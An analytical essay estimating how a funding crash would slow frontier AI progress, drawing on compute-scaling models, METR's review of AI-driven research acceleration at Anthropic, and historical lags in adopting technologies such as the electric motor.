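The model leaves out labour for simplicity, but in an appendix Whitfill and colleagues let software progress depend on researchers as well as experiments, with researchers counting for about two-thirds. OpenAI's staff had been growing about 1.6 times a year. If that continued, halving the growth of compute would cut the growth of the horizon by about 45 per cent, compared with 50 per cent in the simple model. By the same arithmetic, stopping compute growth would cut horizon growth by about 90 per cent. A crash would probably slow hiring as well, which would bring the result closer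 to that of the simple model.

This check covers only human researchers. METR spent months studying how much AI now speeds up research at Anthropic. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, summarises its main finding that Anthropic's models had improved about twice as fast since October 2025 as before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI's own research work probably accounted for most of the gain. A model driven by compute alone leaves out that effect. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of what METR found most informative from the published version, which makes the evidence hard for outsiders to check.

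Another weakness is the reliance on two model families, Llama and Qwen. Both come from companies behind the frontier, and neither came close to the horizons of 2026. Even after the adjustment, their line bends slightly, which suggests that each extra unit of compute helps a little less than the one before. When Whitfill and colleagues refitted the data with a curve that allows for this, the R-squared rose to 0.972 and the delay to a one-week horizon grew from two years to seven. If returns to compute are falling, a slowdown in compute growth would delay progress more than the main forecast implies.

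The most serious problem is that growth in compute never slowed during the period the model describes. Between 2019 and 2025, compute and the horizon both rose steadily, but so did the number of researchers, the amount of training data and much else, which makes it difficult to tell which input mattered. The claim that compute is the cause comes from the model's equations, and the trends are merely consistent with it.

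### What happened to compute and time horizons in 2026

Events since 2024 partly test the rule. If it were exact, the horizon could grow faster only when compute grew faster. Emberson estimates in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* that the world's total AI compute has grown about 3.3 times a year since 2022. But Josh You finds in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* that additions, measured by the computing power of the chips sold each quarter, have grown only about 2.5 times a year since 2024, down from a surge in 2023. Total compute can't outgrow its additions indefinitely, so its growth should slow towards 2.5 times a year even without a crash.

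Some developers have grown faster than the industry by taking a larger share of it. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* puts OpenAI's growth at 3x per year. Anthropic's faster growth is one reason OpenAI's 2025 plan no longer describes the frontier well.

METR published new measurements on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and the length of tasks AI can finish is doubling every 3.6 months.

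| Measure | Growth per year |
|---|---|
| Time horizon, 2019–2025 | about 3.3 times |
| Time horizon, latest estimate | about 10 times |
| World AI compute, since 2022 | about 3.3 times |
| New AI compute sold each quarter, since 2024 | about 2.5 times |
| Anthropic's spending on compute | about 4 times |
| OpenAI's spending on compute | about 3 times |

The horizon's growth rate has roughly doubled without a similar acceleration in compute growth. At the latest pace, one-month horizons would arrive around the middle of 2027, rather than in 2029 as Whitfill and colleagues projected from the old trend.

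Part of the difference could come from the measurements. By March 2026, METR's tasks had become too easy for the best models. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) reports a horizon of about 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, with a range from 5.3 to 66 hours. People's times on the longest tasks were also mostly estimates, since in January METR (2026) had timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more. METR's newest set includes longer tasks, which should help.

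The growth rate of METR's time horizons is more certain than the horizons themselves. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the pseudonymous analyst ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for errors in the human times and found that the doubling time never changed by more than 10 per cent. The horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time could also be wrong if METR gave its harder tasks to more skilled people, which has not been tested.

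The same proportional gain in time horizon may also not represent the same amount of progress at every point on the scale. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains. This would have made progress look too fast while models were moving through the 2-to-30-minute range. It can't explain the pace in 2026, because METR had already estimated GPT-5's horizon at more than two hours in 2025.

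*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) makes a broader objection, based on comparing horizons extrapolated from benchmarks with figures that OpenAI and Google released about their own staff's use of AI. At 80 per cent reliability, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. OpenAI's internal horizon also grew much more slowly between June and October than the benchmark trend. If Naam is right, progress on real work may have stayed closer to the growth of compute than METR's numbers imply.

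But progress on other benchmarks has also sped up, so the acceleration is unlikely to be entirely an artefact of METR's tasks. The forum post *METR Time Horizons* notes that Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score, began to rise about twice as fast in early 2024. In November 2026 Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 on the index, and Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, place it above the trend for models that reason before they answer.

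According to the forum post, developers made rapid gains from 2024 with reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts. It began as a small part of their training compute, so they could scale it up many times over without buying compute any faster than before. After two years, horizons were about ten times as long as they would have been on the old trend. Once reinforcement learning takes a large share of training compute, it can grow only as fast as the total, and progress would depend on compute again. The post's forecast was that this would happen in 2026 or 2027, but METR's latest doubling time shows no sign of it yet.

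If half of the recent growth in the horizon comes from compute and half from sources that need no extra compute, then stopping compute growth would lengthen the horizon's doubling time from 3.6 months to 7.2, about the same as in 2019–2025. This case is optimistic, because reinforcement learning eventually needs more compute and AI systems that do research also run on chips. The flat-compute example, in which the horizon doubles only once in three years, is the pessimistic case. If compute growth stopped for a long time, progress would probably fall between the two, and closer to the pessimistic case the longer the stop lasted.

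Even in the generous case, the delay would be noticeable. Going from a one-week horizon to a one-month horizon requires two doublings, which would take about 7 months at the current pace and about 15 if the growth rate halved. Going from one week to a working year requires nearly six doublings, which would take about 20 months at the current pace and about 41 at half the growth rate.

### Why a crash might hurt AI more than it hurt the internet

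Frontier AI progress has come from exponential growth in compute and software, which has relied on exponential growth in investment and in the number of people in the field. Even a crash that only stopped investment from growing would break that pattern. Many other technologies keep improving after their funding falls because they don't need ever larger budgets. Apple, for instance, held more than $250 billion in 2017 and had no good way to spend most of it, so a shortage of outside money would hardly have held back the iPhone.

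In the model, with e at 0.45, moving from a one-week to a one-month horizon takes about 21 times as much effective compute. If compute and software contributed equally, each would have to grow 4.6-fold, which would take about 15 months on the old trend. If compute were flat and b equalled 1, getting the whole gain from software would take about 16 years. By contrast, the internet of 2001 could carry more traffic and services over cables that companies had already laid.

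Slower progress might also put off investors, and the loss of funding would slow progress further. Bengio and colleagues note that developers have announced hundreds of billions of dollars of data centres as a bet that computing power will remain important. Investors who lost faith in that bet would have little reason to finance the next, larger round.

The outcome could be milder, because companies have already committed to much of the compute due in 2027. A cut in investment in early 2027 might not slow the growth of compute much until 2028, and by then a new advance could have brought investors back. Weak progress would then have little time to reduce investment further.

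The argument also does not cover every kind of progress. The gains from reinforcement learning came from a change in how developers used their compute, while total compute grew no faster than before. A similar method could appear during a crash. Developers short of chips would have a stronger incentive to look for one but fewer chips to test it with.

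## Can AI that does AI research make up for lost funding?

AI can make up for some lost funding, because it lets the same researchers get more done. The amount depends on how much it speeds them up, and estimates from 2026 range from about 1.3 times to about 12 times. With a speedup of 1.3 times, a severe crash would still cut the pace of progress by nearly half. With a speedup of about four times, a developer could keep up its old pace at first, but the developer would slow down within a year unless its AI kept getting better at research.

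### Greenblatt's formula

The main version of the model by Whitfill and colleagues has no term for researchers, so it can't represent AI that does their work. Ryan Greenblatt's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* (Redwood Research, April 2026) proposes a simple formula that can. Mythos Preview was a model that Anthropic used internally but did not release to the public. In its published description of Mythos Preview, Anthropic appeared to report that the model made its staff about four times as productive, and Greenblatt worked out what would follow if that were true.

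The formula for software progress is:

pace of software progress = (labour speed-up)^0.55 × (experiment compute)^0.45

Each quantity is a multiple of its value on the old trend, so 1 means no change. The exponents add up to 1, so doubling both inputs doubles the pace. If the labour speed-up is 4 and experiment compute stays on trend, the pace is 4^0.55, or about 2.1 times the old pace.

Greenblatt attributes about two-thirds of AI progress to software and one-third to growth in training compute. The overall pace is therefore:

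pace of AI progress = 2/3 × pace of software progress + 1/3 × growth of training compute

With a labour speed-up of 4 and training compute growing as before, this comes to 2/3 × 2.14 + 1/3, or 1.76.

The labour speed-up is a demanding measure because it covers thinking, reading and meetings as well as coding. Hiring four times as many people would help much less than a speed-up of 4, because a larger team does not get proportionally more done. Completing work that would have taken four times as long without AI does not prove a speed-up of 4 either, because people with AI take on tasks they would otherwise have skipped. Greenblatt doubted that Anthropic had reached 4 and guessed about 1.55.

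### What a crash does to the pace

Suppose a crash leaves a developer with half the experiment compute it would have had and stops its training compute from growing. The training term falls to zero, and experiment compute contributes a factor of 0.5^0.45, or 0.73. Without any help from AI, the pace is therefore 2/3 × 0.73, or 0.49 of the old trend.

The table also shows the results with two other pairs of exponents, which Greenblatt considers somewhat plausible.

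| Labour speed-up | No crash | Crash | Crash, if labour counts for more (0.7 and 0.3) | Crash, if compute counts for more (0.3 and 0.7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 0.49 | 0.54 | 0.41 |
| 1.3 times | 1.10 | 0.56 | 0.65 | 0.44 |
| 4 times | 1.76 | 1.05 | 1.43 | 0.62 |

With the main exponents, a developer needs a labour speed-up of about 3.7 to keep its old pace through this crash. Even with a speed-up of 4, its progress would be 40 per cent slower than it would have been without the crash. That is about as fast as in 2024, but much slower than in the month before the crash.

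If Anthropic gave up all its short-term compute deals and protected its paying customers, its spending on research compute could fall by more than 70 per cent. If experiment compute fell to 30 per cent of trend and AI made research labour four times as fast, research would advance at 0.83 times its trend pace.

### What METR found inside Anthropic

The most detailed evidence on the size of the speed-up comes from METR, which had staff working at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that a team equivalent to about two and a half full-time people interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment, although Anthropic let it use its models for free, mostly to analyse the data. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast,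 Mostly Redacted* (2026) reports that METR neither requested nor received access to the unreleased models, and that Anthropic could refuse individual requests.

METR's main public measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. From October 2025, Anthropic's scores rose 1.9 times as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. The 95 per cent confidence interval is 1.5 to 2.8, but it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. When METR varied its method of analysis, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9.

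The estimate also fell to 1.4 when METR included models from every developer. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do. Anthropic's progress was also relatively slow before late 2025, which makes any later gain look larger. Mowshowitz notes that data from unreleased models raised the estimate from an earlier figure of about 1.7.

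METR's overall estimate that progress had about doubled also drew on evidence it could not publish. Most of the team supported the estimate, which covers only well-specified tasks. METR's staff were confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. They guessed that AI accounted for about 80 per cent of the acceleration by October 2026, and that other factors had probably played a large part in late 2025. Anthropic's staff disagreed about AI's share, and one thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. A crash that stopped hiring would remove that source of progress too.

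Anthropic withheld evidence, including estimates of software progress and details of possible bottlenecks. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said these details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divides compute between safety and making models more capable. METR disclosed that a team member had received a job offer from Anthropic during talks with the company and turned it down, and that a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work.

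Anthropic's private estimates were close to METR's. Brinsa reports that the company said publicly in August that AI had not yet doubled the speed of its research. The private version of the same report gave a central estimate of just below a 2x speedup, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) calls it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

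If progress has doubled and AI supplied 80 per cent of the gain, AI alone raised the pace to about 1.8 times its earlier level. Under Greenblatt's formula, software must then be improving 2.2 times as fast as before, which takes a labour speed-up of about 4.2. In the crash above, the pace would fall to 1.07. This result depends less on the exponents than the table suggests, because if labour has a weaker effect, the speed-up must already be larger to explain what METR saw. The pace in the crash would be 1.19 or 0.90 with the two other pairs of exponents.

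So if METR is right, a crash this severe would return Anthropic to roughly the speed of 2024 and early 2025. That agrees with the optimistic case for time horizons, in which half of recent progress needs no extra compute.

### How much of the gain came from compute?

Karthik Tadepalli, who writes the newsletter Beyond Imitation, first endorsed METR's findings and then changed his mind. In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* (2026), he points out that METR ruled out training compute as the cause, but not experiment compute. If Anthropic had doubled its experiment compute relative to trend, Greenblatt's formula would give an overall pace of 1.24 without any help from AI.

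Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, also argues that Anthropic had every reason to buy more experiment compute as it gained from AI, because researchers who write tests faster can each use more chips. Tadepalli calculates that AI's share of the acceleration then falls below 50 per cent. If labour speed-up and experiment compute rise by the same factor, their exponents split the credit 55 to 45, so METR's 80 per cent becomes 44 per cent for AI and 36 per cent for compute.

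Anthropic's spending gives this argument some support. Epoch AI's estimate for 2025 implies that the company spent about $1 billion a quarter on research and training compute. By the third quarter of 2026, it was spending nearly $7 billion a quarter on everything except serving customers. Its spending grew faster than the fourfold annual growth that You found for its whole compute bill. But this spending includes training compute as well as research. Anthropic also paid extra for short-term deals, so its stock of chips grew by less than its spending.

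The high price of those deals also weakens Tadepalli's case. A company would match its researchers' gains with equal gains in compute only if extra compute cost no more than what it already had. Anthropic was paying significantly more for extra compute, so it probably bought less than Tadepalli's argument requires. AI's share would then be between 44 and 80 per cent.

The dispute matters a lot in a crash, because a developer keeps its AI tools when funding dries up but may lose its extra chips. Suppose labour speed-up and experiment compute both rose to 2.2 times their old trend, enough to explain the same acceleration. If the crash then cut experiment compute to half its old trend, research would run at 0.75 times its old pace, compared with 1.07 times if AI tools alone had caused the acceleration.

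### How fast do researchers really work with AI?

Anthropic's staff gave the highest figure. In informal emoji polls on Slack, they estimated that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster on average in October 2026. METR treated the polls as very loose evidence. In a review of an earlier risk report, METR (2026) had already criticised Anthropic's use of a staff survey, objecting to the small sample and the way Anthropic framed the questions.

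People are poor judges of their own speed. Kwa (2026), writing in a personal capacity for METR, recalls an experiment in which software developers thought AI had made them about 20 per cent faster when it had slowed them down by about 20 per cent. The developers used tools from early 2025, and many had little experience with them, so the experiment is better evidence of how reliable self-reports are than of how much today's AI speeds people up.

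Tadepalli tests the high figures by asking what else they would imply. If Anthropic's researchers were 7 times faster, the company should prefer either losing 91 per cent of its experiment compute or dismissing 98 per cent of its researchers to losing its best AI models. Tadepalli doubts that anyone at Anthropic would accept either trade.

Tadepalli reports that when OpenAI asked its researchers, the median researcher would give up 30 per cent of the team's compute, or 40 per cent of its staff, to use the best current AI instead of GPT-5.2, an older OpenAI model. In Greenblatt's formula, a labour speed-up of about 1.3 makes up for losing 30 per cent of compute. Tadepalli gets about the same figure from the answer about staff.

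The 1.3 probably underestimates the full labour speed-up, because the researchers compared new AI with older AI rather than with no AI. If, for illustration, GPT-5.2 already made them 1.5 times as fast, the full speed-up would be nearly 2. Tadepalli also expects the true figure to be a little higher than the survey implies. Even with a speed-up of 2, the pace in the crash would be only 0.71.

Kwa used measured output rather than self-reports. In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic reported that each engineer contributed eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as before AI tools became common, but warned that this almost certainly overstated the productivity gain. Kwa assumes that researchers used to spend half their time on code and that AI does not help with the other half. Under these assumptions, research output is multiplied by 8^0.5, or about 2.8.

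This result barely depends on how easily code and other work substitute for each other. If they are hard to substitute, AI must have made coding extremely fast to produce eight times as much code, which leaves researchers much more time for everything else. But AI often writes longer code for the same job, and some of the extra code has little value. After allowing for such problems, Kwa's central estimate is about 2.5. Others at METR disagree with Kwa's assumptions.

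A speed-up of 2.5 would give a pace of 0.81 in the crash. The 2.5 figure is a reasonable middle estimate for Anthropic because it is based on output and falls between the OpenAI survey's figure and the one implied by METR's 80 per cent. However, it dates from July, and Anthropic has had better models since then.

### Can AI come up with the ideas?

AI can speed up research labour by helping people without replacing them, and most of the evidence is for this kind of speed-up. One Anthropic researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to set up, and that they now tried far more of them. METR concluded that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, but researchers described "signs of life", which suggested that such contributions could come soon.

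Anthropic had made a similar distinction in April 2026, in its published description of Mythos Preview. Kwa quotes the company as saying that the gain was mostly in "engineering execution rather than research judgment" and that it fell well short of doubling the overall pace of progress. Anthropic had not published the method behind that estimate when Kwa wrote, and it has built better models since.

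Both accounts suggest that AI learned to carry out experiments before it learned to choose good ones. If a developer dismissed its best researchers in a crash and relied on AI, it would probably lose more than the formula implies, because Greenblatt's labour figure covers people working with AI.

Benchmarks may also overstate how well AI does research. According to METR's *Notes*, project maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI-written code changes that passed the automatic tests on a standard benchmark. That check, from March 2026, used earlier models. METR's estimate for Anthropic has a similar limit because it covers tasks with clear answers. In *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, Lorica (2026) doubts that the result applies directly to more complex work.

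### Why the formula may be too generous

Greenblatt's formula has separate terms for the labour speed-up and for experiment compute, but AI that does research also needs chips, so a developer that loses half its compute may also have to ration the AI that its staff use. If rationing reduced the labour speed-up from 4 to 2.5, the pace in the crash would fall from 1.05 to 0.81. Mowshowitz quotes the forecaster Peter Wildeford, who estimates that developers use something like 10,000 times as much compute to run their own AI as members of the public use.

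Outsiders don't know how much of a developer's compute goes to AI agents and how much to experiments. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that developers report how they allocate compute and how much of their research AI performs. Reporting these figures regularly would help settle Tadepalli's dispute with METR and show how much losing chips would hurt each developer.

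Labour and compute may also be poor substitutes. In Greenblatt's formula, enough labour can replace any amount of lost compute. Greenblatt thinks this is roughly right for changes of less than about 30 times, but economists often use a more general formula that allows for bottlenecks. One version of it, with the same weights, is:

pace of software progress = 1 / (0.55 / labour speed-up + 0.45 / experiment compute)

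With experiment compute at half its trend, a labour speed-up of 4 gives an overall pace of 0.64 instead of 1.05, and even an unlimited labour speed-up gives only 0.74. Researchers would have many ideas but too little compute to test them all, so no AI assistant, however good, could restore the old pace.

METR's findings are some evidence against a bottleneck this severe. In this version, if experiment compute had stayed on trend, even an unlimited labour speed-up would raise the overall pace to only 1.81. AI would have had to make Anthropic's researchers almost infinitely fast to account for 80 per cent of a doubling in pace. Either labour and compute are better substitutes than this, or experiment compute rose above trend, as Tadepalli argues. In that case, the bottleneck could be real, and Anthropic may have avoided it by paying for more compute.

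Lorica reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. But a funding crash would create one by making compute scarce.

Software progress may also depend on larger training runs. Greenblatt adds the contributions of software and training compute as if freezing one would not affect the other. Epoch AI warns in *The least understood driver of AI progress* that much of the measured gain from software might come from a few methods that work better at larger scale. If so, a developer that froze its training compute would lose some software progress as well. Epoch AI also says that different statistical assumptions could change some estimates of software progress by almost a factor of ten, so Greenblatt's two-thirds is uncertain.

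### Why a fixed speed-up wears off

Greenblatt's formula gives the pace at one moment and deliberately leaves out diminishing returns. It therefore allows a developer with frozen compute to keep going at its old speed, while progress in the model by Whitfill and colleagues eventually dies away. The two fit together as one equation:

growth rate of software ∝ (labour speed-up)^0.55 × (experiment compute)^0.45 / A^b

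Here A is the level of software, and b measures how quickly new ideas become harder to find. On the day of the crash, A has not yet changed, so the equation gives Greenblatt's result. After that, A rises while compute does not.

Whitfill and colleagues cite an estimate that the exponent on experiment compute is about 0.95 times b. Greenblatt's exponent of 0.45 therefore implies that b is about 0.5, which gives a milder slowdown than the value of 1 used in the earlier flat-compute example. The next table uses b = 0.5 and a trend of 3.5-fold software improvement a year. In it, experiment compute halves on the first day and stays at that level, while training compute remains constant. The last column shows how many months the three years of progress would have taken at the old pace.

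| Labour speed-up | Pace at the start | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years | Progress in 3 years, in months at the old pace |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.49 | 0.33 | 0.25 | 0.21 | 11 |
| 1.3 times | 0.56 | 0.37 | 0.27 | 0.22 | 12 |
| 4 times | 1.05 | 0.53 | 0.35 | 0.26 | 18 |
| 4 times, tripling every year | 1.05 | 0.81 | 0.73 | 0.69 | 29 |

A fixed labour speed-up of 4 hides the effect of the crash at first and gives the developer about seven more months of progress over three years. But after three years its pace is only slightly higher than that of a developer with no AI help, because it has used up more of the easy ideas. With b = 1, its pace would fall further, to 0.15.

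*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) makes the same point about Anthropic's present speed. Cotra, who works at METR but did not see the unredacted report, estimates that doubling overall progress at first requires speeding up labour by a factor of 4 to 9. Keeping progress doubled requires a larger speed-up every month, and Cotra estimates perhaps 10 by November 2026. This is close to the 12 in the Slack polls, though such loose evidence cannot confirm it.

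AI could therefore offset a long crash only if it kept making researchers faster. Even when the labour speed-up rises from 4 to 108 in three years, as in the last row of the table, the pace settles at about two-thirds of the old trend. Anthropic's staff reported a rise of that order in 2026, from a median of 4 times in a March survey to an average of 12 in the October polls. The two surveys asked people in different ways, so the change between them is a poor measure of growth.

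Better software makes AI systems better at AI research, and they could then improve the software further. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* describes a sharp disagreement between researchers who expect this loop to fit years of progress into one year and others who expect limited compute or the growing difficulty of finding ideas to stop it. A crash would make the loop harder to start. Anthropic's gains in 2026 came while it was buying more compute than ever, and a developer with frozen training compute would have to get the next tripling from models no larger than those it already had.

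## Why does the use of a new technology lag behind its invention?

People have to pay for a new technology, learn what it is good for and reorganise their work around it, so its use lags behind its invention. Over the past two centuries, the average country began using a major new technology more than 40 years after its invention. AI has reached people much faster. A funding crash would lengthen the parts of the delay that depend on money and leave the rest largely unchanged.

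### The electric motor

The economic historian Paul David gave the best-known account of this delay in "The Dynamo and the Computer" (1990). Economists were puzzled that American firms had been buying computers for decades without any clear gain in productivity. David replied that the dynamo, a machine that generates electricity, had also taken about 40 years to make factories much more productive.

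Before electricity, a factory's steam engine or water wheel turned long metal shafts hung from the ceiling, and belts connected the shafts to the machines. The shafts turned all day even if only a few machines were working, and a breakdown could stop a whole room. Devine dates the first use of electric motors in factories to about 1883, a year after Thomas Edison began selling electric power, in *An Historical Perspective on the Value of Electricity in American Manufacturing*.

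At first, owners replaced the steam engine with a large electric motor and kept the shafts and belts. One textile mill in Connecticut ran 1,200 looms from a single motor. In the 1890s some factories began to give each group of machines its own motor and a shorter shaft. Later they got rid of the shafts and put a motor on every machine, an arrangement called unit drive.

Unit drive brought the largest gains, mostly because it changed the rest of the factory. Machines no longer had to stand in rows under a shaft, so engineers could arrange them in the order the work required. Buildings could be lighter and single-storey because their walls did not have to support heavy shafts. Workers could also rearrange one department without shutting down the others.

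The table uses Devine's figures for American manufacturing. Electricity's share means its share of the power capacity that drove machines.

| Decade | Electricity's share, start to end | Change in output per hour of work | Change in output per unit of capital |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1889–1899 | under 1% to 5% | +15% | −10% |
| 1899–1909 | 5% to 25% | +14% | −15% |
| 1909–1919 | 25% to 53% | +12% | −18% |
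| 1919–1929 | 53% to 78% | +72% | +52% |

Electricity's share of factory power grew about tenfold between 1899 and 1919, but output per hour grew no faster than before. The large gains came in the 1920s, when more than half of that power was already electric.

David and Wright (1999) explain in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity* that replacing a steam-powered plant that still worked was unprofitable. The owner had already paid for the old plant, so the choice was between its running costs and the full price of a new one. Keeping the old plant was usually cheaper until it wore out. Devine (1983) reports in *From Shafts to Wires* that some older plants kept their long shafts until the 1960s.

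Several things changed around 1920. Power from large regional utilities had become much cheaper after about 1914, partly because the utilities had escaped regulation by town governments. Mass immigration from Europe ended, and industrial wages, relative to other prices, rose to 50 to 70 per cent above their level a decade earlier. Conditions also favoured investment, so firms built new plants designed for unit drive. Electricity was therefore not the only cause of the productivity growth of the 1920s, but David and Wright found that growth sped up in 13 of 14 major industry groups, which suggests that the causes affected most of manufacturing.

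In *Gains from factory electrification*, Damron found that widespread electrification of North Carolina factories between 1905 and 1926 depended on capital markets as well as on the power grid. Past spending on older technology held back established manufacturers.

### Was the delay really about reorganisation?

Fiszbein, Lafortune and colleagues (2020), in *Powering Up Productivity*, dispute part of David's explanation. They suspected that electricity was at first too expensive for most factories to gain much from it. To test this, they used American data from 1890 to 1940 to compare industries that needed a lot of power with industries that needed little. They checked whether the difference was larger in counties within 70 kilometres of an early hydroelectric plant, where power was cheaper.

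Productivity gains near hydroelectric plants began by 1900. By 1920, productivity in industries that used a lot of power, relative to industries that used little, had grown about 10 per cent more in counties near the plants than in counties farther away. When Fiszbein and colleagues compared industries without using location, they found the long delay that David described. The delay was therefore long for the country as a whole, but much shorter where electricity was cheap.

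Factories near hydroelectric plants also reorganised quickly. Within ten years of electricity's arrival, power-hungry industries there used more capital per worker and had changed the mix of skills they employed. The method compares industries and places, so it can't measure how fast the whole economy would have changed if power had been cheap everywhere.

This is a reason to expect a shorter delay for AI, because a firm does not need to be near a data centre to use a model at the going price. But ten years would still be a long time compared with the pace of frontier research. If the latest pace measured by METR could last a decade, AI time horizons would double more than 30 times.

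### How long the lag usually is

In *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (2010), Comin and Hobijn measured the lag for 15 technologies in 166 countries over two centuries. On average, countries adopted a technology 45 years after its invention. Differences in adoption accounted for at least a quarter of the differences in income per person between countries.

Records rarely show exactly when a technology arrived in a country, so Comin and Hobijn inferred the date from how its use grew. In their model, the curve of use rises steeply soon after a technology arrives, because each new version adds a lot to what people can do with it, and then flattens. A country that starts ten years late has roughly the same curve, shifted ten years to the right. So a country whose curve is still bending sharply when another's has straightened out probably started later.

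An earlier draft, Comin and Hobijn (2008), put the average lag at 47 years. The method produced precise and plausible estimates for about two-thirds of the 1,278 technology-country pairs. The standard deviation was 39 years, so the average is a poor guide to any single case. Differences between technologies explained 54 per cent of the variation, and differences between countries explained 18 per cent.

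These lags end when a technology arrives in a country, which can be long before most people there use it. They also cover many poor countries, where technologies used to arrive much later. So 45 years underestimates the time to wide use and overestimates the time before a rich country starts using a technology.

Comin and Mestieri (2017), in *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?*, extended earlier work to 25 technologies in 139 countries and found an average lag of 42 years between invention and use. The lag was much shorter for newer technologies.

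| Technology | Year of invention | Average lag, in years |
|---|---|---|
| Spinning machines | 1779 | 130 |
| Passenger railways | 1825 | 73 |
| Telephone | 1876 | 49 |
| Electricity | 1882 | 47 |
| Cars | 1885 | 36 |
| Personal computers | 1973 | 14 |
| Mobile phones | 1973 | 14 |
| Internet | 1983 | 6 |

The lags in Western and other countries also became more alike. On the trend lines that Comin and Mestieri fitted, a technology invented in 1820 took about 37 years to reach Western countries and 79 years to reach the rest. One invented in 1983 took 11 and 14 years. Extended to 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, the lines would give lags of about 8 and 9 years. AI spread far faster than that, since people in most countries could use a chatbot within months.

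However, Comin and Mestieri found that the gap between Western and other countries in how intensively they use a technology once it has arrived was wider for newer inventions. The average country outside the West used these technologies about 47 per cent as intensively as Western countries did. An update published by the World Intellectual Property Organization, *How do new technologies diffuse*, added digital and clean-energy technologies and found similar results, with an average lag of 41 years and an intensity of 53 per cent in developing countries.

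Comin and Mestieri do not try to explain why intensity diverged, though they mention possible reasons, such as a lack of credit or of things a technology needs, like roads for cars. Their result suggests that counting users is a poor way to judge AI's spread. OpenAI's comparison of customers on the same plan showed that a large gap in intensity can exist even where everybody has access.

### The productivity J-curve

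Firms pay for reorganisation long before they benefit from it. "The Productivity J-Curve" (Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson, 2021) describes the result. When a general-purpose technology appears, measured productivity at first falls below its true level and later rises above it, so a graph of the error looks like a J.

The cause is a gap in how output is measured. A firm that adopts a new technology has to train staff, rewrite procedures and organise its data, which creates something valuable that statisticians mostly don't count as output.

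Suppose a firm has 100 workers who make $10 million of goods a year, and ten of them spend a year redesigning how it works. That year the firm makes only $9 million of goods with the same staff, so its measured productivity falls by 10 per cent, even if the redesign is worth the $1 million of lost output. The next year all 100 workers return to production and the new process raises output to $11.5 million. Measured productivity rises by 28 per cent, although the firm produces only 15 per cent more than when it started.

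Brynjolfsson and colleagues estimated that by the end of 2017 American productivity was about 16 per cent higher than official figures showed, once they counted hidden investment linked to computers and software. They had to infer what that investment was worth from firms' stock market values, so inflated share prices could make the estimate too high.

In *The Rise of Industrial AI in America*, McElheran, Yang and colleagues (2025) used US Census Bureau data on manufacturers for 2017 and 2021. They found that firms that adopted AI lost productivity at first, and that the loss was only partly an accounting error. Unfinished goods piled up, and the firms bought more robots and cut staff. Early adopters that got through the initial losses later grew faster on average.

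That condition matters in a crash, because a firm needs cash or patient lenders to get through a bad year or two. It also means that the average gain among the survivors is probably larger than the gain a firm should expect when it starts. In MIT Sloan's *The 'productivity paradox' of AI adoption in manufacturing firms*, McElheran says that AI "isn't plug-and-play" and requires changes throughout a firm. The data end in 2021, before chatbots were common. A factory that installs AI to control its machines also probably faces a deeper dip than an office that buys subscriptions.

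### Which delays depend on money?

The table sorts the main causes of delay by how much money can shorten them.

| Cause of delay | What it means for AI | Can money shorten it? |
|---|---|---|
| Equipment | Subscriptions, computing power and sometimes new machines | Yes |
| Training | Courses and paid time to practise | Mostly |
| Integration | Connecting AI to a firm's own records and software | Mostly |
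| Learning | Finding out which uses are worth having | Only a little |
| Redesign of work | Changing who does what, and in which order | In part |
| Regulation | Getting permission, or waiting for the rules to change | Hardly |
| Liability | Settling who pays when the AI makes a mistake | Hardly |

Manufacturers reported a similar mix of barriers in an earlier Census Bureau survey. The Technology Policy Institute's *AI Productivity and Uptake in Firms, the 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) lists cost, a lack of clear uses and a lack of skills as the main barriers. More money would help with cost and skills but would do little for a manager who can't think of a use for AI. Factories with higher productivity in 2019 were also less likely to report using AI by 2021, which would be odd if a shortage of money were the main obstacle.

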